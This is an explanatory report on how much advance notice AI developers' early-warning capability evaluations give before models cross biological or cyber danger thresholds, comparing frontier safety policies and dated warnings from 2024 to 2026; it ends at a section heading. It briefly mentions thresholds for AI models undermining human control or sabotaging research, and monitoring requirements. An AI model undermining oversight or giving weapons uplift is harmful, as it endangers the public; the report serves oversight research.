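# Measuring how much lead time AI early-warning evaluations provide

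## What an early-warning evaluation is and what its lead time measures

An early-warning evaluation is a test that an AI developer runs on a model to learn whether it is getting close to a dangerous ability, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon. The test is easier than the dangerous task, so a model should pass it first, and the developer can use the time in between to prepare. Google DeepMind, the company behind the Gemini models, published its first safety framework in May 2024. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) promised that the company would run such tests often enough to have notice before a model reached a dangerous level, but did not say how much notice. The length of that notice is the lead time, and it is hard to measure, mainly because nobody sees when a model becomes dangerous.

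Developers run these tests under frontier safety policies, in which a company states which abilities concern it and what it will do when a model has them. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compares these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which lists twelve companies with a policy, nine of which define capability thresholds. A capability threshold is the level of a dangerous ability at which the policy requires stronger safeguards. Anthropic (the maker of Claude), OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind use different words for much the same ideas.

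### From a threat model to an alert threshold

A threshold starts from a threat model, a step-by-step account of how harm would come about. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) gives a cyber example in which someone has to decide whether to allow the release of an AI system that might let software developers with no security training attack critical infrastructure. The example is about insiders, developers who already work at the facility. The evaluation therefore doesn't need to test general programming, basic knowledge of the plant, or scouting the network from outside, because insiders already have these abilities or have no use for them. They lack the skill of lateral movement, which means moving from one machine to the next inside the network while still being able to run malicious code.

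The threshold is the level at which that skill becomes dangerous. Malicious code that ordinary security software catches does little damage on a monitored network, so Gekker and colleagues suggest setting the threshold at code that can move through the network with a high probability of evading standard security products.

They also advise testing both at the critical level and within a margin below it, where tests can give early warning. For example, a developer could switch off the monitoring and test whether the model can move through an undefended network. A model that fails will presumably also fail against working defences, but one that succeeds may still be unable to evade them. Moving through the undefended network is therefore a precursor task, meaning one that is necessary but not sufficient for the dangerous ability. The alert threshold is a result on the precursor task, such as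 success on ten of twenty practice networks, that the developer has agreed in advance to treat as a warning.

Early-warning evaluations in biology work the same way, but with more steps. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include all three developers, reports in its *Issue Brief* (2025) that member companies' policies share one core threshold, which it calls "non-expert uplift". Uplift is how much better people do a task with a model's help than without it. In OpenAI's version, which METR quotes, a model reaches the threshold when it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. A novice trying to create and use such a threat faces a series of bottlenecks, including acquiring materials and equipment, troubleshooting laboratory protocols, and releasing the agent. The Forum recommends testing models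 against each bottleneck separately.

A test of written troubleshooting questions is therefore a natural precursor, and matching trained biologists' scores would be a plausible alert threshold. A model could do so without crossing the capability threshold because, as the Forum points out, good information may not be enough for someone without a laboratory or access to dangerous materials. The Forum also doubts that any single evaluation can settle whether a model has crossed the threshold, and wants developers to consider several kinds of evidence together.

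Vague wording in the thresholds adds to the difficulty. Gekker and colleagues ask that experts looking at the results be able to agree on whether a model has crossed a threshold, but most published thresholds do not meet that standard. The Forum concedes that "significant" uplift has no agreed meaning. The cyber threshold in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, requires "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". Two competent people could apply that wording to the same test results and arrive at crossing dates many months apart.

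Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds "marginally earlier" than its capability thresholds, to allow for the possibility that a model reaches a capability threshold before the next round of full assessment. If the pace of progress makes the safety buffer between the two thresholds look inadequate, the company may test more often or move the alert threshold. An alert serves this purpose if it goes off at the last assessment before the model crosses the capability threshold, so the notice it gives could be anywhere from a few days to a whole assessment cycle.

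### Why developers want notice

Safeguards take time to build. In October 2024 Anthropic said its teams were "currently developing and building" the measures it would need for models above its next threshold. Anthropic (2026), the company's log of changes to its policy, still includes the plan. Access controls would vary with the type of customer. Classifiers, smaller models trained to spot dangerous requests and answers, would check conversations as they happened, and slower monitoring would review them afterwards. A fourth layer would detect and patch new jailbreaks (tricks for getting around the safeguards).

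Some security measures take even longer to put in place because they depend on staff and buildings. A company cannot hire and train a security team in the week after a bad test result. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can remove the developer's safeguards. Anthropic's plan included requiring more than one person to approve access to the weights, allowing only approved software to run on company computers, and physically sweeping for listening devices. For models that reach its misuse thresholds, Google DeepMind recommends measures that may include dedicated insider-risk teams, background checks and round-the-clock incident response.

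The deadline also depends on the threshold. OpenAI's policy has two levels, High and Critical. At High, the company must have appropriate security controls while it develops the model, and safeguards against misuse before it deploys the model. At Critical, it must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. A warning about a Critical ability therefore has to come earlier to be as useful, because the model may reach that level partway through training, months before any launch date.

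A developer can always get an earlier warning by making the precursor task easier, but it will then spend money and delay products over models that were never close to dangerous. Gekker and colleagues warn that overly strict evaluations lead to needless restrictions, and that the tests may have lost credibility by the time a real danger appears.

### Three vocabularies

According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research institute GovAI, Anthropic was the first company to publish a policy of this kind, in September 2023. The policy's best-known term, AI Safety Level (ASL), refers to a set of safeguards, though readers often take it for a grade of ability. Anthropic (2026), the February post introducing the third version of the policy, describes the original scheme as a series of if-then commitments: if a model exceeds a certain level of ability, the company moves from one set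 of safeguards, such as ASL-2, to a stricter one, such as ASL-3. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined. The abilities had separate labels, CBRN-3 and CBRN-4, named after chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The third version stopped using ASLs as its organising scheme but kept the name. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July, commits Anthropic to maintaining "ASL-3 protections" and attaches them to two thresholds, one for non-novel and one for novel chemical and biological weapons. The short labels for these, CB-1 and CB-2, appear in secondary accounts of Anthropic's system cards, the reports that accompany new models. *CB Threat Models* explains CB-1, and ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records a change to CB-2. Until May 2026, CB-2 was about assistance to moderately resourced teams with expert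 backing. Since then it has required that a model could stand in for world-leading specialists. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but anyone dating a crossing of CB-2 still needs to say which wording they mean.

OpenAI's two levels apply to biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. High covers abilities that significantly increase the risk from existing routes to severe harm, and Critical covers abilities that open a new kind of route. OpenAI says its testing aims to detect these levels themselves, so a warning about an OpenAI model will probably be a statement that the model is near one of them.

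Google DeepMind calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels, or CCLs, and defines each as the minimum set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm along some foreseeable path. Its term for the warning, "alert threshold," is the most explicit of the three vocabularies. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company assesses how far the model is from the CCL and draws up a response plan.

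Google DeepMind's framework has also included Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs) since 17 April 2026. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of GovAI, explains that an alert threshold indicates that a model may be approaching a CCL, whereas a TCL is a separate capability threshold for significant but not severe harm, with its own assessment and mitigations. The two are easy to confuse because the updated announcement of the framework, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), presents TCLs as a way to spot less extreme risks sooner. Google DeepMind runs early-warning evaluations for TCLs too. A model that reaches the biological TCL has probably moved closer to the biological CCL, but the company has not said that reaching the TCL counts as a warning of the CCL.

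The chemical and biological thresholds of the three companies look like matching pairs until one sets them side by side.

| Developer | Lower threshold | Higher threshold | Baseline for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CB-1: significantly helps people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and deploy, known weapons | CB-2: substitutes for the scarce specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise need for a novel weapon | The best AI models of 2023 (stated for CB-2) |
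| OpenAI | High: gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or completes the engineering or synthesis of a threat without human intervention | Tools available in 2021 (stated for High) |
| Google DeepMind | TCL: uplift to actors with low to medium resources, with a material risk of significant harm | CCL: uplift to the same actors, with additional expected harm at severe scale | A world without generative AI |

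Anthropic and OpenAI separate their levels mainly by who gets help and whether the weapon is new. Google DeepMind separates its levels by the scale of the harm, and the GovAI commentary criticizes the framework for not explaining where "significant" ends and "severe" begins. The same model could cross one company's lower threshold well before another's, so a crossing date depends on the threshold as well as the model. The fixed baselines at least keep the thresholds from moving. The Frontier Model Forum notes that when a company compares its model with whatever tools exist at the time, the model's relative contribution can seem to shrink even as its absolute ability grows.

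### Crossing, designation and lead time

A hypothetical developer has two models, Larch-1 and its direct successor, Larch-2. On 1 March, Larch-1 crosses the alert threshold in a biological test. On 1 September, late in its training, Larch-2 becomes able to give novices the help that the capability threshold describes, but nobody notices. On 1 October, after a month of testing, the developer announces that it will treat Larch-2 as over the capability threshold.

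The crossing date is 1 September, when a model first had the threshold capability, whether or not anyone knew. The announcement on 1 October is a designation, which is a formal decision to treat a model as being at a threshold. Outsiders can look up when a designation was made, but usually not when a crossing happened. The crossing date is known here only because the example is made up.

Many designations are also weaker evidence than this one. A company makes a precautionary designation when it cannot rule the capability out but has not shown that the model has it. Anthropic reported in its February post that its models came to pass most of the biological tests it could run quickly. It could then no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies gave ambiguous results, and by the time one finished, more powerful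 models were available. In such cases the company applied the safeguards anyway. The date of a precautionary designation therefore shows when the developer could no longer rule the capability out, but models may have crossed the capability threshold earlier or later, or not at all.

At Google DeepMind, a model reaches the TCL for stealth and situational awareness when the company "cannot rule out" that the model would significantly undermine human control. This threshold doesn't distinguish a precautionary designation from a confirmed one, because failing to rule out the danger is enough to meet it.

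Lead time is the date of the event minus the date of the warning:

lead time = event date − warning date

Larch-1's warning on 1 March had a lead time of six months to the crossing on 1 September and seven months to the designation. Lead time is negative when the warning comes after the event. Suppose Larch-1 itself had already acquired the ability on 1 February, but the company's tests had been too weak to reveal it. The warning would then have come a month after the crossing, while its lead time to the designation would still have been seven months.

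There are four ways to express a lead, because six months can be ample or useless depending on what else happens in that time. In calendar time, the Larch warning came six months before the crossing. In model generations, it came one generation before, because the crossing happened in the next model. In effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, the lead was a factor of four if Larch-2 used twice the computing power of Larch-1 and algorithms twice as efficient (2 × 2 = 4). The fourth measure is the safeguard margin, which is the lead time minus the time the developer needs to put the required safeguards in place. If those safeguards take eight months to build, the margin is 6 − 8 = −2 months, meaning the company had a dangerous model for two months before its safeguards were finished.

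## Choosing the warning date and the event date

Larch-1's warning on 1 March came six months before the crossing and seven months before the designation, so the developer could correctly report either figure as the lead time. A real case has more dates to choose from, because a company learns about a model's abilities gradually and tells different people at different times. Readers therefore can't interpret a lead time unless they know which warning and which event it was measured between.

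### Dates that could count as the warning

The earliest candidate for the warning date is usually the date of an internal test result, so the testing schedule limits when a warning can come. In METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample policy, a hypothetical company would run light tests each time effective compute doubles, after each phase of post-training (the later training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant), and before giving the model new tools.

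Internal results are also easy to pick out in hindsight. Suppose a model solves six of twenty biology problems where its predecessor solved one. People will remember the jump as a warning if the next model turns out to be dangerous, and forget it otherwise. After a crossing, someone who looks for an earlier rise in scores will nearly always find one, so lead times measured from such rises tend to be too long.

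An alert threshold avoids this problem because the developer picks the score in advance. Under METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies behind the leading developers, the company publishes two sets of scores. If a model scores below the "early warning thresholds", the company is confident that the model lacks the dangerous ability. The "hazardous capability indicators" are the company's best estimate of how a model with the ability would perform. Once a model passes an early warning threshold, the company can no longer be confident that it lacks the ability, but a model that matches the indicators probably already has it. If a model passes both between one test and the next, the company gets no advance warning.

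Even then, the date can be ambiguous because some tests take a long time. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) notes that developers can run automated question sets fairly quickly but often learn little from them, while studies with human participants take longer and give better evidence. If an alert rests on a human study, the warning could date from the day the study began, the day the data came in, or the day the company's managers saw the analysis. The last is the fairest choice, since nobody can prepare based on a result they haven't seen.

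Outsiders mostly have to rely on published statements, such as a company's remark that its next model may cross a threshold. These statements have exact dates that anyone can check, but they tend to come late. Under METR's template for smaller developers, a company publishes its capability report within two weeks of approving the report or putting the model on sale, whichever comes later, so the public could first learn of a worrying result two weeks after launch.

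The remaining candidate is a forecast of when a model will reach a threshold. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) describe Google DeepMind's approach to preventing misuse, in which the company can prepare safeguards according to when it expects a model to reach a threshold. They argue that work on safeguards against severe harms has to start before there is clear evidence of the abilities that could cause them.

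European rules have made such forecasts routine for some companies. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out safety commitments for companies that sign it. Signing is voluntary, but the European Commission accepts the code as an adequate way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories divide each risk into tiers, which work much like capability thresholds, and estimate when they will have a model above the highest tier that any of their models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it can draw on surveys or on forecasts made jointly with other developers. Signatories must also state their assumptions and explain how uncertain the estimate is. METR suggests reporting the dates by which the company sees a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of reaching the next tier.

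A forecast contains several dates, but its warning date can only be the day the company issued it. Suppose that on 1 June Larch's developer gives a 10% chance of crossing the threshold by 1 August, 50% by 1 December and 90% by the following June. If Larch-2 crosses on 1 September, the forecast has a lead time of 92 days. Anyone who planned around the 50% date expected 183 days, about twice as long.

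Not every forecast is a warning, since even one that predicts a late crossing gives some chance of an early one. An analyst could count only forecasts that give at least an even chance of a crossing within six months. The June forecast would just qualify under that rule, but not if the limit were three months. Unless the analyst chooses the rule beforehand, forecasts have the same hindsight problem as internal scores.

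### Dates that could count as the event

An early-warning evaluation is meant to anticipate the true crossing, but outsiders can at best work out an earliest and a latest date for it.

A company knows when training ends but may never announce the date. The date is also ambiguous, because pretraining can finish well before post-training does. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a benchmark may reveal little about a model before fine-tuning, so the developer may not yet know what the model can do when pretraining ends. Someone who stole the weights at that point could do the fine-tuning themselves.

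First internal use is the day staff start using the model for the company's own work. This date matters most for models that could automate AI research or sabotage it. METR's example policy requires a developer to have monitoring and permission limits in place before deploying such a model internally. The developer must also announce that a model has reached the sabotage tier even if it never releases the model, because without a rule like that, outsiders may never learn the date.

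Designations and releases are usually public, but a release may be spread over months. METR suggests that companies start with vetted customers and widen access as they watch how people use the model. "Release" could then mean either the first customer's access or general availability. For signatories of the EU code, the relevant legal step is placing the model on the market. The code (Samwald and colleagues) requires a full risk assessment before that step, which probably encourages companies to settle their designations shortly before launch.

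The last candidate is the date when another developer releases a comparable open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download and run. From then on, people can get the ability without going through the original developer's safeguards.

### One history with twenty-four lead times

A fuller version of the Larch story has a date for each of these. On 1 February, Larch-1 solves six of twenty biology problems, below the alert threshold of ten. On 1 March, after the testers improve their prompts, it solves eleven. The developer issues its forecast on 1 June. Larch-2 crosses the capability threshold on 1 September, finishes training on 10 September, and goes into internal use on 15 September while the safety team is still testing it. On 20 September, the developer says in a safety report on a smaller product that its next large model may cross the capability threshold. It designates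 Larch-2 on 1 October and releases it on 1 November. A comparable open-weight model comes out on 1 March of the next year.

The table gives the lead time in days for each pair of dates.

| Event | Test score, 1 Feb | Alert, 1 Mar | Forecast, 1 Jun | Published statement, 20 Sep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True crossing, 1 Sep | 212 | 184 | 92 | −19 |
| End of training, 10 Sep | 221 | 193 | 101 | −10 |
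| First internal use, 15 Sep | 226 | 198 | 106 | −5 |
| Designation, 1 Oct | 242 | 214 | 122 | 11 |
| Public release, 1 Nov | 273 | 245 | 153 | 42 |
| Open-weight equivalent, 1 Mar | 393 | 365 | 273 | 162 |

With the same tests and models, the results range from more than a year's notice to a warning that came 19 days late. The company could truthfully claim that it warned the public six weeks before release, and a critic could just as truthfully reply that the model had already been dangerous for almost three weeks by then.

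Some of the variation is unrelated to test quality. Using the open-weight model as the event instead of the crossing adds 181 days to every column. Most of that time depends on the developer's launch schedule and on how quickly its competitors catch up.

### Which event matters to whom

Groups that have to prepare for a dangerous model face different deadlines, so it makes sense to measure lead time for each group separately, from the day the group could have known to the day it had to be ready.

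The people who protect a model's weights have the earliest deadline. They need notice before training ends, because the weights are worth stealing as soon as the model has the ability. Both of METR's templates go further and require the security measures to be in place before the company develops a model that reaches the threshold. Larch-2's training run started on 1 April. If METR's requirement means before the run starts, the alert gave the security team 31 days' notice, compared with 193 days if the deadline is the end of training. The June forecast would have come 101 days before the end of training but 61 days after the start.

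A company can also gain time by pausing development. Under METR's template for smaller developers, a company that starts a full evaluation and can't confirm within four weeks that its security is adequate must halt further frontier development until it can. A short lead time is less worrying if the company would actually halt.

The teams that build misuse safeguards can usually work until release. For a biological threshold, METR's example requires much the same layers of safeguards as Anthropic's plan of October 2024, plus thousands of hours of attempts to find a universal jailbreak, which defeats the safeguards in general. Larch's developer had 245 days for this after the alert on 1 March. But if the company lets its own staff use the model freely, it needs any safeguards against insiders by 15 September, 47 days before release.

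Governments and outside defenders have the latest deadline, since they mostly need to act before the ability is widely available, but they also tend to hear last. A government that relied on the statement of 20 September had 162 days before the open-weight model came out. The EU's arrangement, set out by Samwald and colleagues, could help because signatories must send their frameworks, including the forecasts, to the Commission's AI Office within five business days of confirming them. If the Office had received the June forecast by about 8 June, it would have had 266 days. But signatories may go up to twelve months between full reviews of a framework if nothing prompts one sooner, so the Office could have only an old forecast.

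### How far open-weight models lag behind

The Larch timeline allows four months between the release of the original model and that of its open-weight equivalent. That figure comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. On 29 May 2026, Edwards and Emberson reported in its *Open-weight models* pages that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January. Epoch AI measures the lag with its Capabilities Index, an aggregate score of general ability. It puts the average gap at 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its earlier estimate was three months and 7 points.

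The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates that leading open-weight models trail the frontier on cyberattacks by four to seven months (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, July 2026). The lag was six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI calls this gap a "preparation time" for defenders who can use the best closed models.

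The two ends of the range come from different tests. On 70 short tasks covering skills such as finding vulnerabilities and breaking cryptography, GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. AISI also ran a simulated attack on a corporate network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in this attack as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released in November 2025, nearly seven months before GLM-5.2. AISI considers the simulated attacks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan.

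These figures may be too short or too long. According to the LessWrong post *How far behind are open models*, public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applied fully to Epoch's index, four months would become nearly eight. In the other direction, AISI says it probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. It also ran them through third-party hosts, which can degrade a model and make the gap look bigger, according to the LessWrong post.

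The lag may also be different for the next dangerous ability. AISI saw some of its largest ever jumps in cyber ability in two closed models from April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and doesn't claim to know whether open models will match them on the same schedule. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that in a later joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, the open model Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but remained well behind the leading American models on offensive cyber tasks. AISI also warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber results. That leaves only Epoch's general figure for a biological threshold like Larch's, and nobody has shown that biological ability spreads at that rate.

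Both organisations count from one release to another, so the lag begins when the closed model is released. A government that gets no warning before then has only the lag as lead time, which was 120 days in the Larch case. Theft could shorten that, since a stolen copy might circulate well before any competitor catches up.

### Developers choose their designation dates

Most attempts to measure lead time from public records end up using the designation as the event. The main objection to this is that the developer decides when to designate, so the interval partly measures the developer's policy. The lead to designation is a sum of two parts:

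warning to designation = (warning to crossing) + (crossing to designation)

For Larch's alert this is 184 + 30 = 214 days. Only 184 of those days are notice, because the company spent the other 30 testing and reaching a decision after the model was already dangerous.

Suppose the company had delayed designation until the day of release. The lead to designation would have been 184 + 61 = 245 days, and the delay would have made its early-warning system appear to give a month more notice. A more cautious company might have designated Larch-2 on 1 July, halfway through training, because it could no longer rule the ability out. Its lead would have been 184 − 62 = 122 days. By this measure, the cautious company appears to have had half the notice of the slow one, although the alert and the threshold crossing fell on the same dates for both.

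Developers have some freedom over when to designate a model. According to the Frontier Model Forum, when a model turns out to have the skills that experts thought were holding novices back, the developer may put precautionary safeguards in place or go on to a larger study that simulates much of an attack. Two companies with identical results could therefore designate their models months apart. Money could also influence the choice, since a designation commits the company to expensive safeguards.

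One company's choices can also influence the dates that others record. In its example policy, METR notes that the developers of Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think all took a precautionary approach to the biological threshold. METR then presumes that any model with similar scores on biological benchmarks has also reached the threshold, unless better evidence, such as a laboratory study, shows otherwise. This is a reasonable policy when nobody has a direct measurement, but the dates on which a company that adopts it records its own threshold crossings will depend partly on how cautious three other companies were in 2025.

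Designations are the best available event date because they are the only events in the public record that have a date and are about the threshold. Nobody observes the moment a model crosses the threshold, companies seldom publish when training ended or internal use began, and release dates don't show whether a model is dangerous. Designations also matter in their own right. A company's policy typically requires it to have stronger safeguards in place at designation, so the time from warning to designation is how long the company had to prepare them.

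That reply justifies collecting designation dates, but not treating them as crossing dates. A seven-month lead to a designation is evidence that a company had seven months to prepare for a decision it controlled, but much weaker evidence that the tests gave notice of the danger. Comparisons are safest between models from the same developer under the same policy wording, because the company's habits are more likely to stay constant. Comparisons between developers are the most likely to mislead, because a shorter lead at one company may only mean that it was quicker to admit it could not rule the ability out.

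## The warnings and designations from 2024 to 2026

Seven public warnings from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are specific enough to measure a lead time from. Five came before or on the same day as a designation. The developer said its model had the dangerous ability in only one of those five cases. The other four designations were precautionary.

### Coding rules

Companies phrase their warnings differently, and hindsight makes warnings easy to find. The table below therefore follows fixed rules.

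A statement counts as a warning if the developer made it publicly, on a date that outsiders can establish at least roughly, about a particular capability threshold. The developer must also have said that a model had passed an alert threshold or was close to the capability threshold, or that a coming model might reach it. General remarks about rapid progress don't count, and neither do announcements that the company is preparing for a higher level of risk.

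That last exclusion removes one plausible case. In February 2025 OpenAI rated a model Medium for cybersecurity for the first time. The model powered deep research, a ChatGPT tool that searches the web and writes reports. With web access, the model solved 70% of professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking puzzles that involve finding a hidden string in a deliberately vulnerable system. Without web access it solved 47%, and OpenAI attributed most of the difference to the model finding hints and published solutions online. In a passage of its *Deep research system card* headed "Preparing for High Risk", OpenAI promised harder tests and more work on safeguards, but it did not say that it expected a coming model to reach High in cybersecurity. Counting the passage anyway would move OpenAI's first cyber warning almost nine months earlier.

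The warning date is the day of publication, because outsiders can't tell when a company's managers first saw a result. The table puts "by" before a date when the record shows only that the warning came no later than that day.

If a developer warned about the same threshold several times, the table uses the earliest warning and the text gives the later ones. But a warning about a developer's next model, or next generation of models, applies only to that model or generation, and it lapses if the developer releases that model or generation without a designation. Otherwise a developer could issue one vague warning and claim years of notice for any later designation.

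A designation is the developer's first formal decision, after the warning, to place a model at the threshold. It also counts if the developer releases a model with the safeguards for that threshold because it can't rule the ability out. Most of the biology cases in the table qualify only under this second criterion. Limiting a launch to selected customers does not count, since a company can have other reasons for doing so.

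The last column records whether the developer said it had shown that its model had the threshold ability, so a "yes" is the company's own claim.

| Developer | Domain and threshold | Warning model and date | What fired | Designation | Ability shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Any ASL-3 threshold | Claude 2, September 2023 | Remark about the next generation | None for that generation | No |
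| Anthropic | Biology, ASL-3 safeguards | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 24 Feb 2025 | Judgment based on mixed test results | Claude Opus 4, 22 May 2025 | No, precautionary |
| OpenAI | Biology, High | Deep research, 25 Feb 2025 | Judgment based on several tests | ChatGPT agent, 17 July 2025 | No, precautionary |
| Google DeepMind | CBRN Uplift Level 1 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, 1 Aug 2025 | Alert threshold | Same model, same day | No, precautionary |
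| Google DeepMind | Cyber Uplift Level 1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, by 1 Aug 2025 | Alert threshold | None as of Gemini 3.1 Pro, 19 Feb 2026 | No |
| OpenAI | Cyber, High | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 19 Nov 2025 (provisional) | Forecast about coming models | GPT-5.3-Codex, 5 Feb 2026 | No, precautionary |
| OpenAI | Cyber, Critical | Astra, 7 Aug 2026 | Preliminary tests and expert assessments | Astra, 1 Sept 2026 | Yes, according to OpenAI |

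Only the two Google alerts came from alert thresholds. In the other five cases, company staff reviewed a range of evidence and decided to issue a warning or designation.

### Biology

#### Anthropic: Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025 with ASL-2 safeguards. In the *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, Anthropic judged the model sufficiently far from the ASL-3 thresholds. It also saw "a substantial probability that our next model may require ASL-3 safeguards", based on its recent tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

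The most direct evidence came from two controlled trials that Anthropic ran with its own employees and with outside participants from the company Sepal. Participants had 12 hours over two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only basic internet resources, while others could also use a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

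| Participants | Average score without the model | Average score with the model | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepal | 24% ± 9 | 50% ± 21 | 50 ÷ 24 ≈ 2.1 |
| Anthropic | 27% ± 9 | 57% ± 20 | 57 ÷ 27 ≈ 2.1 |

Anthropic had decided in advance that an average score of 80% among assisted participants would indicate ASL-3 capabilities. Its threat analysis also suggested that uplift of up to 2.8 times in a realistic trial would keep the risk acceptable, and that uplift of five times or more would add significant risk. Both groups were below these thresholds. Individual scores varied widely, and one Anthropic employee scored 91%, but nobody in either group produced a convincing plan without critical failures.

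The other tests were harder to interpret. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 69.7% on a set of virology tasks that approximates the whole process of acquiring a pathogen. A score below 50% would have ruled out ASL-3 and one above 80% would have ruled it in, so this result was inconclusive. The model beat the human baseline on a multiple-choice virology test with images. It gave better answers than domain experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, well short of Anthropic's threshold of 27.

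Anthropic debated these results internally over several rounds. Its Frontier Red Team ran the tests and wrote a report, which a separate team criticised. Anthropic said it added rounds because of complex patterns in the early results. The warning was therefore a considered judgment rather than a response to any single score.

Anthropic could arguably have given the same warning one model earlier. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as well as its predecessor, the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in the uplift trial and on both the virology and the biological weapons questions. The evidence that the new model was better came mainly from qualitative judgments. Deloitte's experts found it sometimes more accurate and relevant, and Anthropic thought it made fewer mistakes at critical steps.

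The next model was Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released on 22 May 2025 with ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic said in its announcement that it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed them. Its policy requires the stricter safeguards when a model reaches a threshold, and also when the company can't yet show that the model is far enough below it. The announcement contains no test scores, but in it Anthropic said that it had anticipated when launching Claude 3.7 Sonnet that it might take this step. The link between warning and designation is unusually clear here because Anthropic made it itself.

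Anthropic also kept open the possibility of removing the safeguards if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. It hasn't given a firmer verdict on its later models either. In October 2026, the company still wrote in the public summary of its model reports that it was treating models as having the ability, including Claude Haiku 5.5, its newest small model (Anthropic, 2026).

#### OpenAI: deep research to ChatGPT agent

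OpenAI published its system card for deep research on 25 February 2025, one day after Anthropic's warning. OpenAI wrote that several biology tests indicated its models were "on the cusp" of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats, and that it expected models to cross that threshold "in the near future". It rated deep research itself Medium because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat.

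The table shows four of the tests behind that judgment. OpenAI tested versions of the model with and without its safety training, and the scores are for the released version unless marked otherwise.

| Test | Deep research | Human scores for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting with images, multiple choice | 55% (62% without safety training) | Below both scores, on average |
| Published laboratory protocols, short answers | Above 38.4% | 38.4% (experts) |
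| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, multiple choice | 68% to 72%, depending on web access | 63% (80th-percentile PhD), 80% (expert consensus) |
| Errors in common protocols, open-ended answers | 27% to 28% | 42% (median expert), 54% (expert consensus) |

Deep research had passed three of the six human marks in the table, which supports the description "on the cusp". But some of those marks no longer distinguished between models. Every OpenAI model in the virology comparison, including the much older GPT-4o, beat the human average. On the open-ended protocol test, which OpenAI had made harder and more realistic than the multiple-choice original, deep research scored well below the median of 19 scientists. Outside experts who tried the model thought it would not fully enable the average novice. OpenAI regarded all its scores as lower bounds, because better prompting or further training might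 have raised them.

OpenAI changed its policy between the warning and the designation. At the time of the warning, it rated models Low, Medium, High or Critical and could release only those that scored Medium or below with safeguards in place. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), published on 15 April, reduced the levels to High and Critical and allowed OpenAI to release a model with High capability if its safeguards were good enough. The warning and the designation still belong in the same row because High in biology meant meaningful help to novices in both versions. But the designation no longer had quite the same consequence OpenAI had in mind in February.

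The first models OpenAI launched under the new policy were o3 and o4-mini. Deep research had run on an early version of o3, so if the threshold was near, o3 was an obvious candidate to reach it. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card* reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group determined that neither model reached High in any category. The February warning still stood, because it was about the near future rather than the next model in particular.

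On 18 June, OpenAI warned again, in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), that it expected upcoming models to reach High. It confirmed that o3 was still below that level. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, told Axios for *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) that he expected "some of the successors" of o3 to reach it. The company gave no date.

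The designation followed on 17 July, when OpenAI released ChatGPT agent. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes it as a model in the same family as o3. It combines deep research's ability to investigate a question in many steps with a browser it can operate and a terminal for running code. *Risky Business*, from NTI, an organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, reports that OpenAI classified the model as having High capability in biology. The decision was precautionary, as METR noted in the example policy described earlier.

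The choice between the February and June warnings makes a large difference to this case. The rules select February, but OpenAI seems to prefer June. Looking back in August 2026 on how its policy had worked, it described June 2025 as the time its models "approached" the High threshold for biology. The June post is also clearer, since OpenAI published it to warn people, while the February statement is a paragraph deep in a technical document. But the February paragraph already has everything a warning needs, and anyone who read it could have started preparing then.

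#### Google DeepMind: Gemini 2.5 Deep Think

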